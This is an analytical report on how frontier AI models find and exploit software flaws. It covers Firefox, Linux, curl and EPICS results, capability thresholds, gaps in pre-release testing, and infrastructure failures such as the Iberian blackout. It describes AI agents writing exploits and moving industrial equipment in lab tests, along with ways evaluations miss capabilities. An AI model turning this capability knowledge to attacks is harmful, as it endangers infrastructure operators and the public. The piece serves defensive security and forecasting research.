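Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that a search with Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security-sensitive bugs in Firefox 148. A later search with an early version of Mythos Preview led to fixes for 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150. Mozilla adds that even one such flaw in a program as well protected as Firefox would have been a red alert in 2025.

The twelvefold difference between the two counts is not a reliable measure of how much better Mythos Preview is at finding flaws. Nothing suggests that Mozilla and Anthropic put equal effort into both searches, and finding 22 serious bugs in the first gave them good reason to search harder in the second. The counts may also cover different things. Carlini and colleagues mention sending Mozilla 112 bugs that Opus 4.6 had found, all of them real, so the 22 are presumably only those that Mozilla considered relevant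 to security.

After a search of Firefox with Mythos Preview, GPT-6 Cyber found 81 more previously unknown vulnerabilities that Mozilla rated as high severity. According to Bot Mutiny, it also showed that 30 known problems were worse than people had thought. A few of the 81 may be in code that Mozilla added after April, and another search with Mythos Preview might have found some of the rest. Still, we would expect this result if stronger models do find flaws that weaker ones miss.

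### Better models or bigger budgets?

Epoch AI suspects that increased spending explains much of the apparent jump in discovery. It counted the serious vulnerabilities published by 21 major organisations and found that the total was 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. These increases coincide with the arrival of Mythos Preview, but also with Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use of its models. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent that much on running them.

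The best evidence that stronger models don't find flaws weaker ones miss comes from curl, a program for transferring data over the internet. Its maintainers check it unusually carefully and had already used several AI tools on it. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability in curl and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found problems at a more advanced level than the earlier tools had.

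This result should lower our estimate of Mythos Preview's advantage, though it is hard to say by how much. The older tools may have been just as good, or curl may have had so few flaws left that even a much better model would have found almost nothing. Anthropic's test on 7,000 entry points avoids this problem and that of the Glasswing budget, because the models faced the same programs and had one try at each. It points to a roughly twofold improvement in causing crashes, which is a real gain but much smaller than the apparent gain in the headline Firefox numbers.

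Epoch AI thinks discovery has improved mainly through fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws matter. These gains are important because human reviewers are often the bottleneck. At Heelan's ratio of 1 to 50, a reviewer who spends an hour on each report needs more than a week of full-time work to reach one useful finding. Anthropic hired security contractors to check 198 of Mythos Preview's reports. They agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and were within one level of it in 98%.

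A model that can write exploits is also better at avoiding false alarms, because a working exploit proves that the flaw is real. So the clear jump in models' ability to exploit flaws probably explains part of the less clear jump in their ability to find them.

### Showing small models the right code

Another objection is that even weak models can recognise these flaws. Epoch AI cites a claim by the security startup AISLE that, when given the relevant code, some small, freely downloadable models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview.

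However, choosing which code to show the model is a large part of the problem. When Heelan increased the amount of code from 3,300 lines to 12,000, o3's success rate at finding the same flaw dropped from 8% to 1%. The whole Linux kernel has about 40 million lines, according to OpenNET. A recognition test also needs a count of false alarms, since a model that called every piece of code dangerous would recognise every flaw.

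AISLE's claim still matters for anyone who can check results easily. They could split a program into small pieces, have a small model examine each one, and automatically test every flaw it suspects. OpenAI's system does something like this with a stronger model. Nobody has to trust the model's judgement if another program can try to trigger each suspected flaw and discard those it fails to trigger. This would work much less well for flaws that don't cause a crash or some other clear signal, because people would have to sort the reports themselves.

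### Newly possible or newly cheap?

A stronger model might find flaws that a weaker one never could, or it might find the same flaws with less effort, and the test results can look identical in both cases. In Heelan's experiment, Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3% of runs and o3 found it in 8%. If those are the true rates and each run is independent, Sonnet 3.7 needs about 100 runs to have a 95% chance of finding the flaw at least once, and o3 needs about 36. So o3 could find this flaw with less effort, but Sonnet 3.7 could find it too.

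A score of zero doesn't prove that a model can't do a task. A model that succeeds in 1% of runs will fail 100 times in a row more than a third of the time, so Sonnet 3.5 might have found Heelan's flaw eventually. Older models might also have taken over the ten programs that only Mythos Preview took over completely, because they had just one try at each entry point. Opus 4.6 did exploit Firefox twice, so strictly speaking, Mythos Preview only reduced the number of attempts those exploits took. Still, a model that fails more than 99% of the time is not much use to an attacker who needs an exploit quickly.

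Compared with human experts, too, stronger models have so far mostly lowered the price of finding flaws. Mozilla has seen no bug from these models that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. It made that judgement in hindsight, and most flaws look findable once somebody has explained them, but Mozilla has years of experience with the work of top researchers. It expects this to remain true because people design software like Firefox in separate parts that others can understand.

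The savings are large. OpenNET compares OpenAI's $1,279 per exploit with the $20,000 to $70,000 that hacking competitions pay for a similar one. Prizes don't measure what an exploit costs to build, but they give some idea of what people expect to be paid for the work. Even specialists rarely find some of these flaws. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* reports that Nicholas Carlini, the lead author of Anthropic's assessment, has used AI to find several flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could exploit remotely. He said, "I have never found one of these in my life before."

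Other people were already finding some of the same Linux flaws as OpenAI. By the end of the ten-day run, 299 of the flaws were under public discussion, which *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes as a third of the total. Developers had added fixes for 61 to the kernel and were preparing patches for 43 more. Radar Digital says these numbers partly reflect the Linux community's independent work, so finding at least some of the flaws did not require GPT-6 Cyber. TechSpot (2026) reports that another AI model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, recently helped find more than 1,000 critical flaws in open-source projects, including Linux. The number of recorded vulnerabilities that developers fix in each kernel release has risen from about 500 to nearly 2,000.

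The best evidence that GPT-6 Cyber did something new is in how it exploited the flaws. In a sample of its exploits, OpenAI identified at least ten techniques that the outside experts it consulted had never seen. OpenAI has kept the details secret for security reasons, so other researchers can't yet judge whether these are new kinds of attack or variations on old ones. Even a new kind of attack might not be beyond human ability, since people discovered Spectre, which was new in 2017.

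## Why might some flaws surface only above a certain level of capability?

So far, stronger models have mostly reduced the effort needed to find software flaws. But some flaws may have a capability threshold, a level of ability below which a model almost never finds the flaw and above which it often does. If thresholds are common, a search that finds nothing today is weak evidence about what next year's model will find in the same code.

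There are three main reasons to expect thresholds: finding a flaw may take many steps in a row, the search may cost more than its results are worth, or the searcher may lack a necessary idea. The reason affects how suddenly flaws would surface as capability grows, and whether anyone could predict it.

### Discoveries that take many steps

Suppose a discovery takes n steps and a model gets each one right with probability p. If the steps are independent and a single mistake ruins the attempt, the chance of success is pⁿ. For ten steps, that is 0.1% when p is 0.5, 11% when p is 0.8, and 60% when p is 0.95. A model that improves steadily at single steps therefore goes from almost never making the discovery to usually making it.

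In *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem*, Naskręcki describes a problem with seven conceptual steps. A language model solved it in only 1 of 11 attempts, although together the attempts contained most of the solution. If the steps were equally hard, the model had about a 71% chance of getting each one right. Raising that to 90% would let it solve the problem nearly half the time.

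In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the formula in reverse to calculate the longest task that a model will complete half the time, which is ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. That is about 7 steps at 90% accuracy per step and about 69 at 99%. The more accurate model looks only slightly better on a test of single steps, but it can handle tasks about ten times as long.

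This change is steep but continuous, and in principle anyone who can measure p can predict it. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a version of the formula fits results from METR, a research organisation that tested AI agents on 170 tasks in software, cybersecurity and related fields. Doubling the length of a task roughly squares the chance of success. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded half the time on tasks that take people 59 minutes. From this, the formula predicts an 80% success rate on 19-minute tasks, while METR estimated that the model reaches that rate on 15-minute tasks.

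People do better on long tasks than the formula predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so the formula predicts 6% at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. Perhaps they notice their mistakes and fix them. But Ord points out that mixing people of different abilities would produce the same pattern.

Some models do worse than the formula predicts. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine mostly older models on four kinds of artificial task. The formula fit best in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. In the rest, performance tended to hold steady and then collapse. In one task, an agent had to follow a trail of links, opening each one to see the next. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time with four links and 87% of the time with eight. From these results, the formula predicts 76% for sixteen links, but the model succeeded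 only 13% of the time. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports a 22% success rate for one model on long tasks where the formula predicts 33%.

One reason is that the steps aren't independent. Sinha and colleagues planted errors in the record of a model's earlier answers and found that the model made more errors of its own. Newer models that reason at length before answering did not have this problem, so the formula may describe them better.

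A chain of steps is much less of an obstacle if the searcher can check each step before going on. With ten steps and a 50% chance at each, a model needs about 1,000 complete attempts on average. If it can retry each step until it succeeds, it needs only about 20 single-step tries. Running the code often allows this kind of checking, which is one reason a good harness helps so much. But checking would have helped less with the OpenBSD flaw, because the mistakes behind it were harmful only in combination.

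Exploits are often chains of several steps. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write that they were most worried by Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into building blocks for an attack and combine them into a complete one. This ability may help explain why the measured jump between models was larger for exploiting flaws than for finding them.

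The chance of discovering any one flaw should therefore rise steeply as AI becomes more capable. The total number of discoveries should rise more gradually, because some flaws take three steps to find and others take thirty. It would jump only if many flaws needed chains of steps of similar length and difficulty.

### When a search becomes worth its price

A search is worth running when the chance of success times the value of the find exceeds the price. Anthropic's thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20 each on average. If one run in a thousand finds a serious flaw, and we ignore lesser finds, the search makes sense only for someone who values the flaw at about $20,000 or more. If the price falls to $2 per run, that threshold falls to about $2,000.

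AI above a certain level of capability could search whole areas of software that nobody has bothered to check, such as a small company's payroll system or the controls of an unpopular brand of pump. Perhaps any competent expert could have found the flaws in them, but nobody had a reason to pay one to look.

Better reasoning has the same effect as a lower price. Here is what a ten-step discovery would cost at $20 per attempt:

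| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all ten right | Average attempts needed | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 1,024 | $20,480 |
| 80% | 11% | 9.3 | $186 |
| 95% | 60% | 1.7 | $33 |

The improvement from 50% to 80% cuts the cost by 99%, even if the price of computing stays the same.

Finding flaws has also required expert labour. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find flaws that would let an attacker run code on a machine remotely. They left it running overnight and had a complete exploit by morning. Someone who previously had to hire a specialist, or spend years becoming one, could now start with a request and a computing budget.

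Searches of a single program can start suddenly, when the cost of finding a flaw falls below what the flaw is worth to someone. Whether the total number of searches also jumps depends on how much the value of a flaw varies between programs. Suppose there are 10,000 programs in which a flaw is worth $5,000 to someone. If the cost of finding one falls from $6,000 to $4,000, all 10,000 become worth searching. But if the values are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between $100 and $1 million, the same fall makes only about 4% of the programs newly worth searching.

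This mechanism should be the easiest of the three to forecast. AI companies publish their prices, and a researcher can measure how many runs a model needs to find flaws in a sample of programs. It is harder to know what a flaw is worth to people who don't advertise their interest.

### Ideas the searcher doesn't have

Repeating a search helps only if each attempt has some chance of success. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) formalizes this. If a model has probability θ of solving a problem in one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in N attempts is 1 − (1 − θ)ᴺ. This approaches 100% as N grows for any θ above zero, but stays at zero if θ is zero. Across a collection of problems, the share the model solves therefore can't exceed the share for which θ is above zero, however many attempts it makes.

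Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model's chance of finding a flaw in any one run may never be exactly zero. But a tiny chance is little different from zero in practice. If the chance is one in a billion and each run costs $20, finding the flaw would cost about $20 billion on average.

The programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, who writes as antirez, argued in April 2026 that weaker models cannot find the OpenBSD flaw, however many times they are run. He thinks repeated runs eventually cover every line of reasoning a model is capable of, and after that only a better model helps. He therefore disagrees with people who compare AI security to a contest of computing power, in which whoever runs the most attempts wins. When he tried weak models on the OpenBSD code, some flagged the missing check or the number comparison, but they did not identify why the two were dangerous together.

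He also noticed that somewhat stronger models were less likely to report any problem. They were capable enough to avoid a false alarm but still couldn't find the real flaw. If this is common, the number of reports could fall before it rises as models improve, and someone who extrapolated from the decline would wrongly conclude that stronger models are worse at finding flaws.

Other tests partly support him. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a review by a security tester, reports that AISLE gave eight cheaper models detailed hints and the relevant code for two flaws. All eight identified the flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, a textbook type of mistake. Only one fully identified the OpenBSD flaw, even though the prompt told the models to think about what happens when the numbers wrap around. Another company, Semgrep, pointed several models, including Opus 4.6, at the right files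 without such hints, and none found either flaw.

These results are consistent with the models lacking a necessary idea, but a few failed trials don't prove that. AISLE later rediscovered the FreeBSD flaw with a very small model by building a system that first narrowed the search, so Semgrep's failures on that flaw did not reflect a hard limit. AISLE has not claimed to have done the same for the OpenBSD flaw.

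Mathematics offers a cleaner comparison because researchers can give many models the same problems many times. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* reports that a 2025 system, ChatGPT Agent, solved 27% of a set of hard problems in a single run and 49% at least once in sixteen runs. Each doubling of the number of runs added less than the one before, with gains of 6.9, 5.9, 4.8 and 4.0 percentage points. Epoch AI estimated that unlimited further runs might add another 6 points.

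Newer models then got past limits that repeated attempts had not. On the hardest tier of the same benchmark, all earlier models together had solved 13 problems. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that a single run of GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of those and four more that no model had solved. Its successor GPT-5.4 Pro solved another, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. So the idea needed to solve a problem may already be in print, as it was for Swanson's fish oil.

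New ideas are the most likely cause of sudden, unpredictable changes in which flaws models can find. A single idea can expose a family of flaws, as Spectre did. Once someone publishes the idea, people can include it in prompts to much weaker models. The level of capability needed to find those flaws could then fall overnight, without any change in the models themselves.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

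Researchers were arguing about sudden changes in ability before AI was finding many zero-days. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. One example is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing, and its developers suggested its basic design might be the problem. Google's PaLM later beat chance with a similar design and about eight times as much training computation.

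In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the jumps came mainly from the scoring. Suppose a model gradually gets better at predicting each digit of a sum, but the test gives credit only if every digit is right. By the chain formula, the score will stay near zero for a long time and then shoot up. When they gave partial credit, GPT-3's apparent jumps in arithmetic turned into smooth curves. They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under two all-or-nothing scores.

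Wei and colleagues had already raised this possibility, but thought it was at best an incomplete explanation. The choice of partial credit is also debatable. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) point out that the score Schaeffer and colleagues used counts 2,724 as a small mistake when the correct answer is 9,724, because only one digit is wrong.

In security, all-or-nothing scoring is often the right choice because an attacker can't do much with 90% of an exploit. If Schaeffer and colleagues are right, the danger can still appear suddenly, but researchers could anticipate it by measuring progress on the intermediate steps.

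Later experiments suggest that some jumps are real. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small models, varying only the random starting point among models of the same size, then tested whether they could add longer numbers than they had seen in training. At many sizes, the models split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed, with few in between. The split remained when the researchers used a continuous score. The share of models that succeeded grew gradually with size, even though the ability jumped in individual models.

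*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a likely cause of sudden jumps in a model's abilities. The researchers examined language models of five sizes, with ten differently initialised copies of each. The copies abruptly learned to continue a repeated sequence at different points in training, and the larger models learned it earlier on average. Each jump coincided with a change in the model's attention patterns, which control the earlier words it uses to predict the next one. When the researchers copied the new patterns into a version of the model saved just before the jump, that version gained most of the ability.

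A study by Sun and Wang, described by Berti and colleagues, is evidence against sudden jumps in capability. It found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks in two collections containing 1,186 and 4,569 models. But the trend across thousands of models would also look smooth if individual models jumped at different points.

We may be able to predict only the odds that a model of a given size has a particular ability. Two companies could spend the same amount on training and end up with models that find different flaws. Nobody has tested this directly on the largest models, because training hundreds of copies would cost too much.

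### What tests before release can miss

Developers could reduce the surprise by testing what a model can do before they release it, but someone has to think of a danger before anyone can write a test for it. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a set of research priorities from a conference with more than 100 participants, gives the example of an AI system that provided bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, which people discovered only after its release. It concludes that tests are not yet good enough to rule out a given harmful ability.

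Researchers can test an AI's ability to find unknown flaws without knowing the flaws themselves. For instance, OpenAI's "critical" rating for hacking ability doesn't depend on any particular flaw. This works because researchers already know that hacking is a danger and can recognise a successful attack. They are much more likely to miss an ability in an area where nobody has built a test.

Developers also can't rely on what they trained a model to do as a guide to what it can do. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to hack. They attribute its skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, which every AI company wants.

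Rules and company policies nevertheless depend heavily on tests. According to *The Singapore Consensus*, regulations and companies' own commitments tie important release decisions to risk assessments, often with thresholds based on test results. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) notes that the European Union's AI Act relies on benchmarks to help identify general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Early drafts of the EU's Code of Practice also gave benchmarks as an example of best-in-class evaluation. The paper, which reviews about 100 critical studies, lists "unknown unknowns" among the systemic flaws of benchmark testing.

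Acting early against a possible danger may prove unnecessary or useless, but waiting for clear evidence may leave society unprepared. *The Singapore Consensus* takes this description of the problem from the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review backed by 33 governments. The *Consensus* recommends methods that nuclear and aviation engineers use for accidents that haven't happened yet, such as mapping how one failure could lead to another. AI developers don't yet use these methods widely.

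Even a well-chosen test can stop being informative once models do very well on it. Mythos Preview did so well on most of Anthropic's security benchmarks that the results could no longer show how much better it was than earlier models. Britain's AI Security Institute has had to keep building harder tests since 2023 for the same reason.

A model may also fail to find a flaw because of poor elicitation, meaning that evaluators didn't use the prompts, tools, training or computing time needed to bring out its full ability. When Epoch AI tried to test GPT-5.2 Pro through its usual software, the connection kept timing out. Epoch's staff then entered the problems by hand on the ChatGPT website, and the model set a record. An evaluator who counted the timeouts as failures would have underestimated the model.

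Small test samples can miss rare successes. If a model succeeds once in every 10,000 attempts on average, an attacker who makes 10,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, but a tester who stops at 100 will probably see no successes.

Finally, a model can gain abilities after its release. ChatGPT Agent went from 27% to 49% on the mathematics problems just by having sixteen tries. AISLE's small model found the FreeBSD flaw only after people built a better search around it. Developers test a model before release with a particular harness and budget, and other people may later use a better harness or a larger budget.

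### Forecasts and open-ended testing

Developers may not have to foresee each ability if they can forecast the general trend. METR found that the length of tasks AI agents could complete with 50% reliability had doubled about every seven months. Security teams can use a trend like this to estimate when long attacks will become practical, though not to predict which flaws attackers will use.

Another possible guide is a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Berti and colleagues describe experiments by Du and others in which scores on several tests stayed near chance until the loss fell below a certain level, then rose quickly, regardless of the model's size. A developer who knew that level could watch for it during training. But Berti and colleagues also cite a study that found two models that predicted text equally well but had very different abilities.

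Trends have had mixed success in predicting AI hacking ability. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, so someone relying on the trend would have expected stronger exploitation, but not so soon. Even this modest forecasting error matters to a security team that has not started preparing, because the team has about seven months less than it expected.

Open-ended testing worked better in this case. After its benchmarks stopped being useful, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview real programs and asked it to find a vulnerability. The tests revealed the model's abilities before any general release, while the company could still restrict access.

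That success depended on how reliably the team could check the reported flaws. The team could just as easily ask a model to find weaknesses in a tax code, but it would have much more trouble telling which answers were right.

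## What undiscovered weaknesses might physical infrastructure have?

Power grids, waterworks and laboratories run on software, and AI can search that software for flaws as it does with Firefox. But a grid can also fail while every program in it works as intended, because of how its parts affect one another. These weaknesses are harder to confirm because nobody can deliberately cause a national blackout to test a suspected one.

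### Old flaws in control software

EPICS (Experimental Physics and Industrial Control System) is free software for monitoring and controlling equipment. About 90 projects use it, including particle accelerators and fusion experiments. *Long-Hidden Flaws Patched in EPICS Research Facility Control Software* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA disclosed four flaws in the software's core in October 2026. Cipher, an AI agent built by the company Causal Security, had found and confirmed them in 3 hours and 49 minutes. In *AI uncovers decades-old vulnerabilities in EPICS software* (The IT Nerd, 2026), Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says the flaws are between 14.5 and 31.5 years old.

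The most serious flaw, which scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity, is a mistake in handling whole numbers that can make the program write outside its memory. In some conditions, this would let an attacker run their own code. The other flaws can crash the software or leak information. Al Bayan's *في أقل من 4 ساعات.. ذكاء اصطناعي يكشف 4 ثغرات* (2026) reports that an attacker could stop an expensive experiment, or perhaps falsify readings and interfere with the controls. Nothing suggests that anyone has done so.

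These were fairly ordinary memory mistakes, so they probably survived because few people had looked for them. Krell points out that auditing unfamiliar software used to take a researcher months and produce only a handful of flaws, so attackers and defenders concentrated on famous products. Cipher started with no knowledge of EPICS. Causal Security's co-founder told reporters that the first phase ran without human help, and that someone then gave one instruction allowing deeper tests in a safe environment. The company is describing its own product, but even if people helped more than this, the search took very little effort.

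Installing the fix is slower because a facility may have to stop its experiments to rebuild its control system. Krell says that many therefore keep the same version for years. The EPICS project has recently released about one version a year, and it advises care when moving existing applications to the current series. Some weaknesses are part of the design. The older EPICS control protocol accepts commands based on the identity that a user and computer present, without cryptographic proof. McIntyre, Williams and colleagues describe work to add verified identities to the newer protocol, which would help even against undiscovered flaws.

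Electricity companies have similar problems. RSA Conference describes four flaws in libIEC61850, free software that carries control and protection messages inside substations. Fixes began to appear publicly on May 8, 2026, but the official release and the advisory explaining them came 76 days later. Until then, anyone who read the changes closely could have recognised the danger before the substations' operators did. ICIT, a cybersecurity think tank, argues that AI speeds up the discovery of flaws more than it speeds up testing, maintenance scheduling and coordination with vendors.

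### The CrowdStrike outage

Companies can seem independent of each other while relying on the same supplier. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Falcon, a program that protects Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of those running Windows. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed treatment.

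CrowdStrike's root-cause analysis traced the crash to a mismatch that had been in Falcon since February. One part of the program expected 21 values, but another supplied only 20. This did no harm at first because the early updates accepted anything in the 21st position, so Falcon never checked it. The July update required a specific value there. Falcon tried to read it from memory it should not have accessed, and because Falcon runs deep inside Windows, the error crashed the whole computer.

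An AI reading Falcon's code could plausibly have found the mismatch. But to find the larger weakness, it would have needed to know which airlines, hospitals and banks ran Falcon on machines they couldn't do without, and how long they would need to recover. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many crashed computers couldn't start properly to receive a correction, so staff had to repair them one at a time.

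### The Iberian blackout

On April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power in Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years. Damian Cortinas, board chair of ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, said nothing in the findings indicated a cyberattack, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage, report says*.

Kurmayer explains in *Iberian Blackout Was ‘First Of Its Kind’, EU Expert Panel Concludes* that earlier blackouts typically followed a sharp drop in voltage. The Iberian blackout came from voltage that was too high. Generators disconnect themselves to avoid damage when the voltage rises too far. In Spain, each disconnection pushed the voltage up further, which made more generators disconnect.

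Voltage depends partly on reactive power, which is energy that flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage, and lines that carry little current raise it. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) identifies several reasons why Spain could not absorb enough:

- Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, whatever the voltage. When they cut their output, they absorbed less.
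- Some conventional power stations did not absorb as much as the rules called for, and paid no penalty for this.
- Operators had to switch on shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, by hand. About 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest.
- Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its main lines, compared with 420 in Portugal, which left little room before generators disconnected.

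Sensible decisions also contributed. Earlier that day, operators had followed a procedure agreed between France and Spain to calm oscillations on the grid. It worked but also raised the voltage, which stayed within the normal range. As with the two mistakes in OpenBSD, someone examining any one of these conditions could reasonably have thought it was safe.

The first major disconnection, at 12:32:57, removed 355 megawatts of generation, and Spain lost another 1,655 megawatts within 20 seconds. Together these losses equalled only about 8% of the 25,638 megawatts of demand that Digital Substation reports Spain finally lost. By 12:33:21 the ordinary power lines to France and Morocco had also disconnected. Automatic defences started cutting off customers, which helps when there is too little generation but does not fix high voltage, and can make it worse by reducing the load on the lines.

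Household solar panels with unconnected owners shared a hidden dependency. Many of their inverters, the devices that link the panels to the grid, switched off because of high voltage. World Game Workshop's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* adds that small solar systems can be sensitive to high voltage even when the voltage on the main lines is acceptable. A grid operator watching only those lines would miss the problem.

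Engineers already understood most of these conditions separately, but had apparently not recognised that the conditions could combine to black out two countries. ENTSO-E (2026) recommends remedies that use existing technology. So the blackout is good evidence that large systems contain unrecognised weaknesses, but weaker evidence that finding them takes superhuman insight.

### Why connected networks can collapse suddenly

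Infrastructures also depend on each other. Power stations need communications networks for their controls, and communications networks need electricity. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2010) models how this mutual dependence affects the way networks fail. It cites Italy's 2003 blackout, in which failing power stations disabled communications equipment, which caused more power failures.

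The model has two networks, and each point in one depends on a single partner in the other. A point works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main cluster of its own network. Suppose an accident destroys some power stations at random. Their partners in the communications network fail, which cuts other communications points off from their main cluster. Those points fail too, along with their partners in the power network, and so on until the damage stops spreading.

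Let p be the share of points that survive the accident, k the average number of links per point, and P the share still working at the end. For large, randomly linked networks, the results are:

- one network alone: P = p(1 − e^(−kP))
- two coupled networks: P = p(1 − e^(−kP))²

The square is there because a point now has to stay connected in both networks. It changes the outcome a great deal. With four links per point, the equations give:

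| Points destroyed at the start | Still working, single network | Still working, coupled networks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 84% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 40% | 53% | 0% |
| 70% | 9% | 0% |

The single network shrinks gradually until 75% of its points are gone. The coupled networks look only a little worse at first, then collapse completely at about 39%. Testing them with small accidents would give almost no warning of this collapse. Buldyrev and colleagues also found that a mix of a few highly connected hubs and many minor points, which helps a single network survive random failures, makes coupled networks more fragile.

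Real grids fit this model only loosely. A failure changes how power flows across the whole grid, so it can overload a line hundreds of kilometres away. In Spain, generators shut down because of the voltage, even though they were still connected to everything they needed. Real dependencies are also rarely total. A communications station, for example, may have batteries. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin showed in a second 2010 paper that making enough points independent of the other network turns the sudden collapse back into a gradual decline.

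More detailed models can reverse the conclusion. In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence*, Korkali and colleagues (2017) simulated power flows and let operators use the communications network to limit a cascade. In most of their cases, closer coupling made the grid safer. The 2010 model is therefore a reason to look for sudden collapses, but it can't show how close a particular grid is to one.

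Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) note in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that electricity and information technology often spread failures to other infrastructure. A search confined to one company or sector could miss the path such a failure would take.

### What AI would need to find these weaknesses

To look for flaws in control software, an AI needs the code and somewhere to run it. Cipher had both because EPICS is free to download. Proprietary controllers are harder to study because the searcher may have to buy the device and extract its software.

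To find a weakness like the Iberian one, AI would need the layout of the grid, the settings at which equipment disconnects, the operators' procedures and a simulator that reproduces fast changes in voltage. A map of the power lines would provide almost none of this. ENTSO-E's panel had 49 members and legal authority to investigate, but took almost eleven months to explain the blackout after it happened. Its data came from many organisations, including makers of solar inverters.

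With good data, AI could help most with analyzing combinations of failures. Grid operators routinely check whether the system would survive the loss of any one major component. A system with 1,000 components has 1,000 such cases, but it has 499,500 possible pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Nobody can study all of those in detail, so an AI that identified the dangerous ones would be valuable both to the operator and to anyone who stole the operator's data.

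The simulator would still limit what an AI could find. If it leaves out household solar panels, no search will reveal that the panels disconnect together. Sharma and Pursiainen argue that AI running infrastructure struggles with cascades that go beyond its training assumptions, though an AI searching a simulator can at least try situations that have never occurred. But a false assumption in the simulator could produce many convincing weaknesses that don't exist, and engineers would have no safe way to test them on the real grid.

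### Tests on industrial equipment

In October 2026 the consulting company Booz Allen published tests of AI agents in an isolated industrial laboratory. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the agents met every objective in eight scenarios. Starting with access to the edge of a network, they reached the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes. They adapted when something blocked them, and they moved physical equipment. Booz Allen has a commercial interest in these results because it sells security services, and a laboratory may be easier to attack than a working plant. Britain's AI Security Institute, which has less commercial interest, tested the AI model Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower, a simulation that involves industrial controls. The model failed most of its attempts.

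Researchers at the security company Forescout used Anthropic's Claude to adapt a working exploit from one model of WAGO industrial controller to another. These controllers are small computers that operate machinery such as pumps and valves. The work took hours and hundreds of dollars, and it left the device unusable, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars*. Jones (2026) reports in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* that water utilities use the kind of controller that Claude could help hackers attack.

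All of these tests concern attacks on equipment. None shows that AI can discover an unknown cascade in a real grid.

### Do secrecy, manual controls and variety help?

Plants differ in their equipment, wiring and procedures, and their operators don't publish the details, so an attacker who has learned to disrupt one waterworks may have to start again at the next. The Forescout experiment partly supports this, because even two models from one manufacturer were different enough to cause trouble. Ruining a controller in a laboratory costs money, and ruining one in a working plant could alert its operators.

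However, a few hundred dollars is a small obstacle, and the Booz Allen agents coped with systems they had not seen before. Secrecy also keeps out independent researchers who would report what they found.

Manual operation protects equipment from remote commands, since a hacker cannot remotely turn a valve that only works by hand. But it can be too slow, as it was for Spain's shunt reactors. Manual controls seem most useful when staff have hours to respond, such as when restoring a water supply, and least useful against cascading failures that take seconds.

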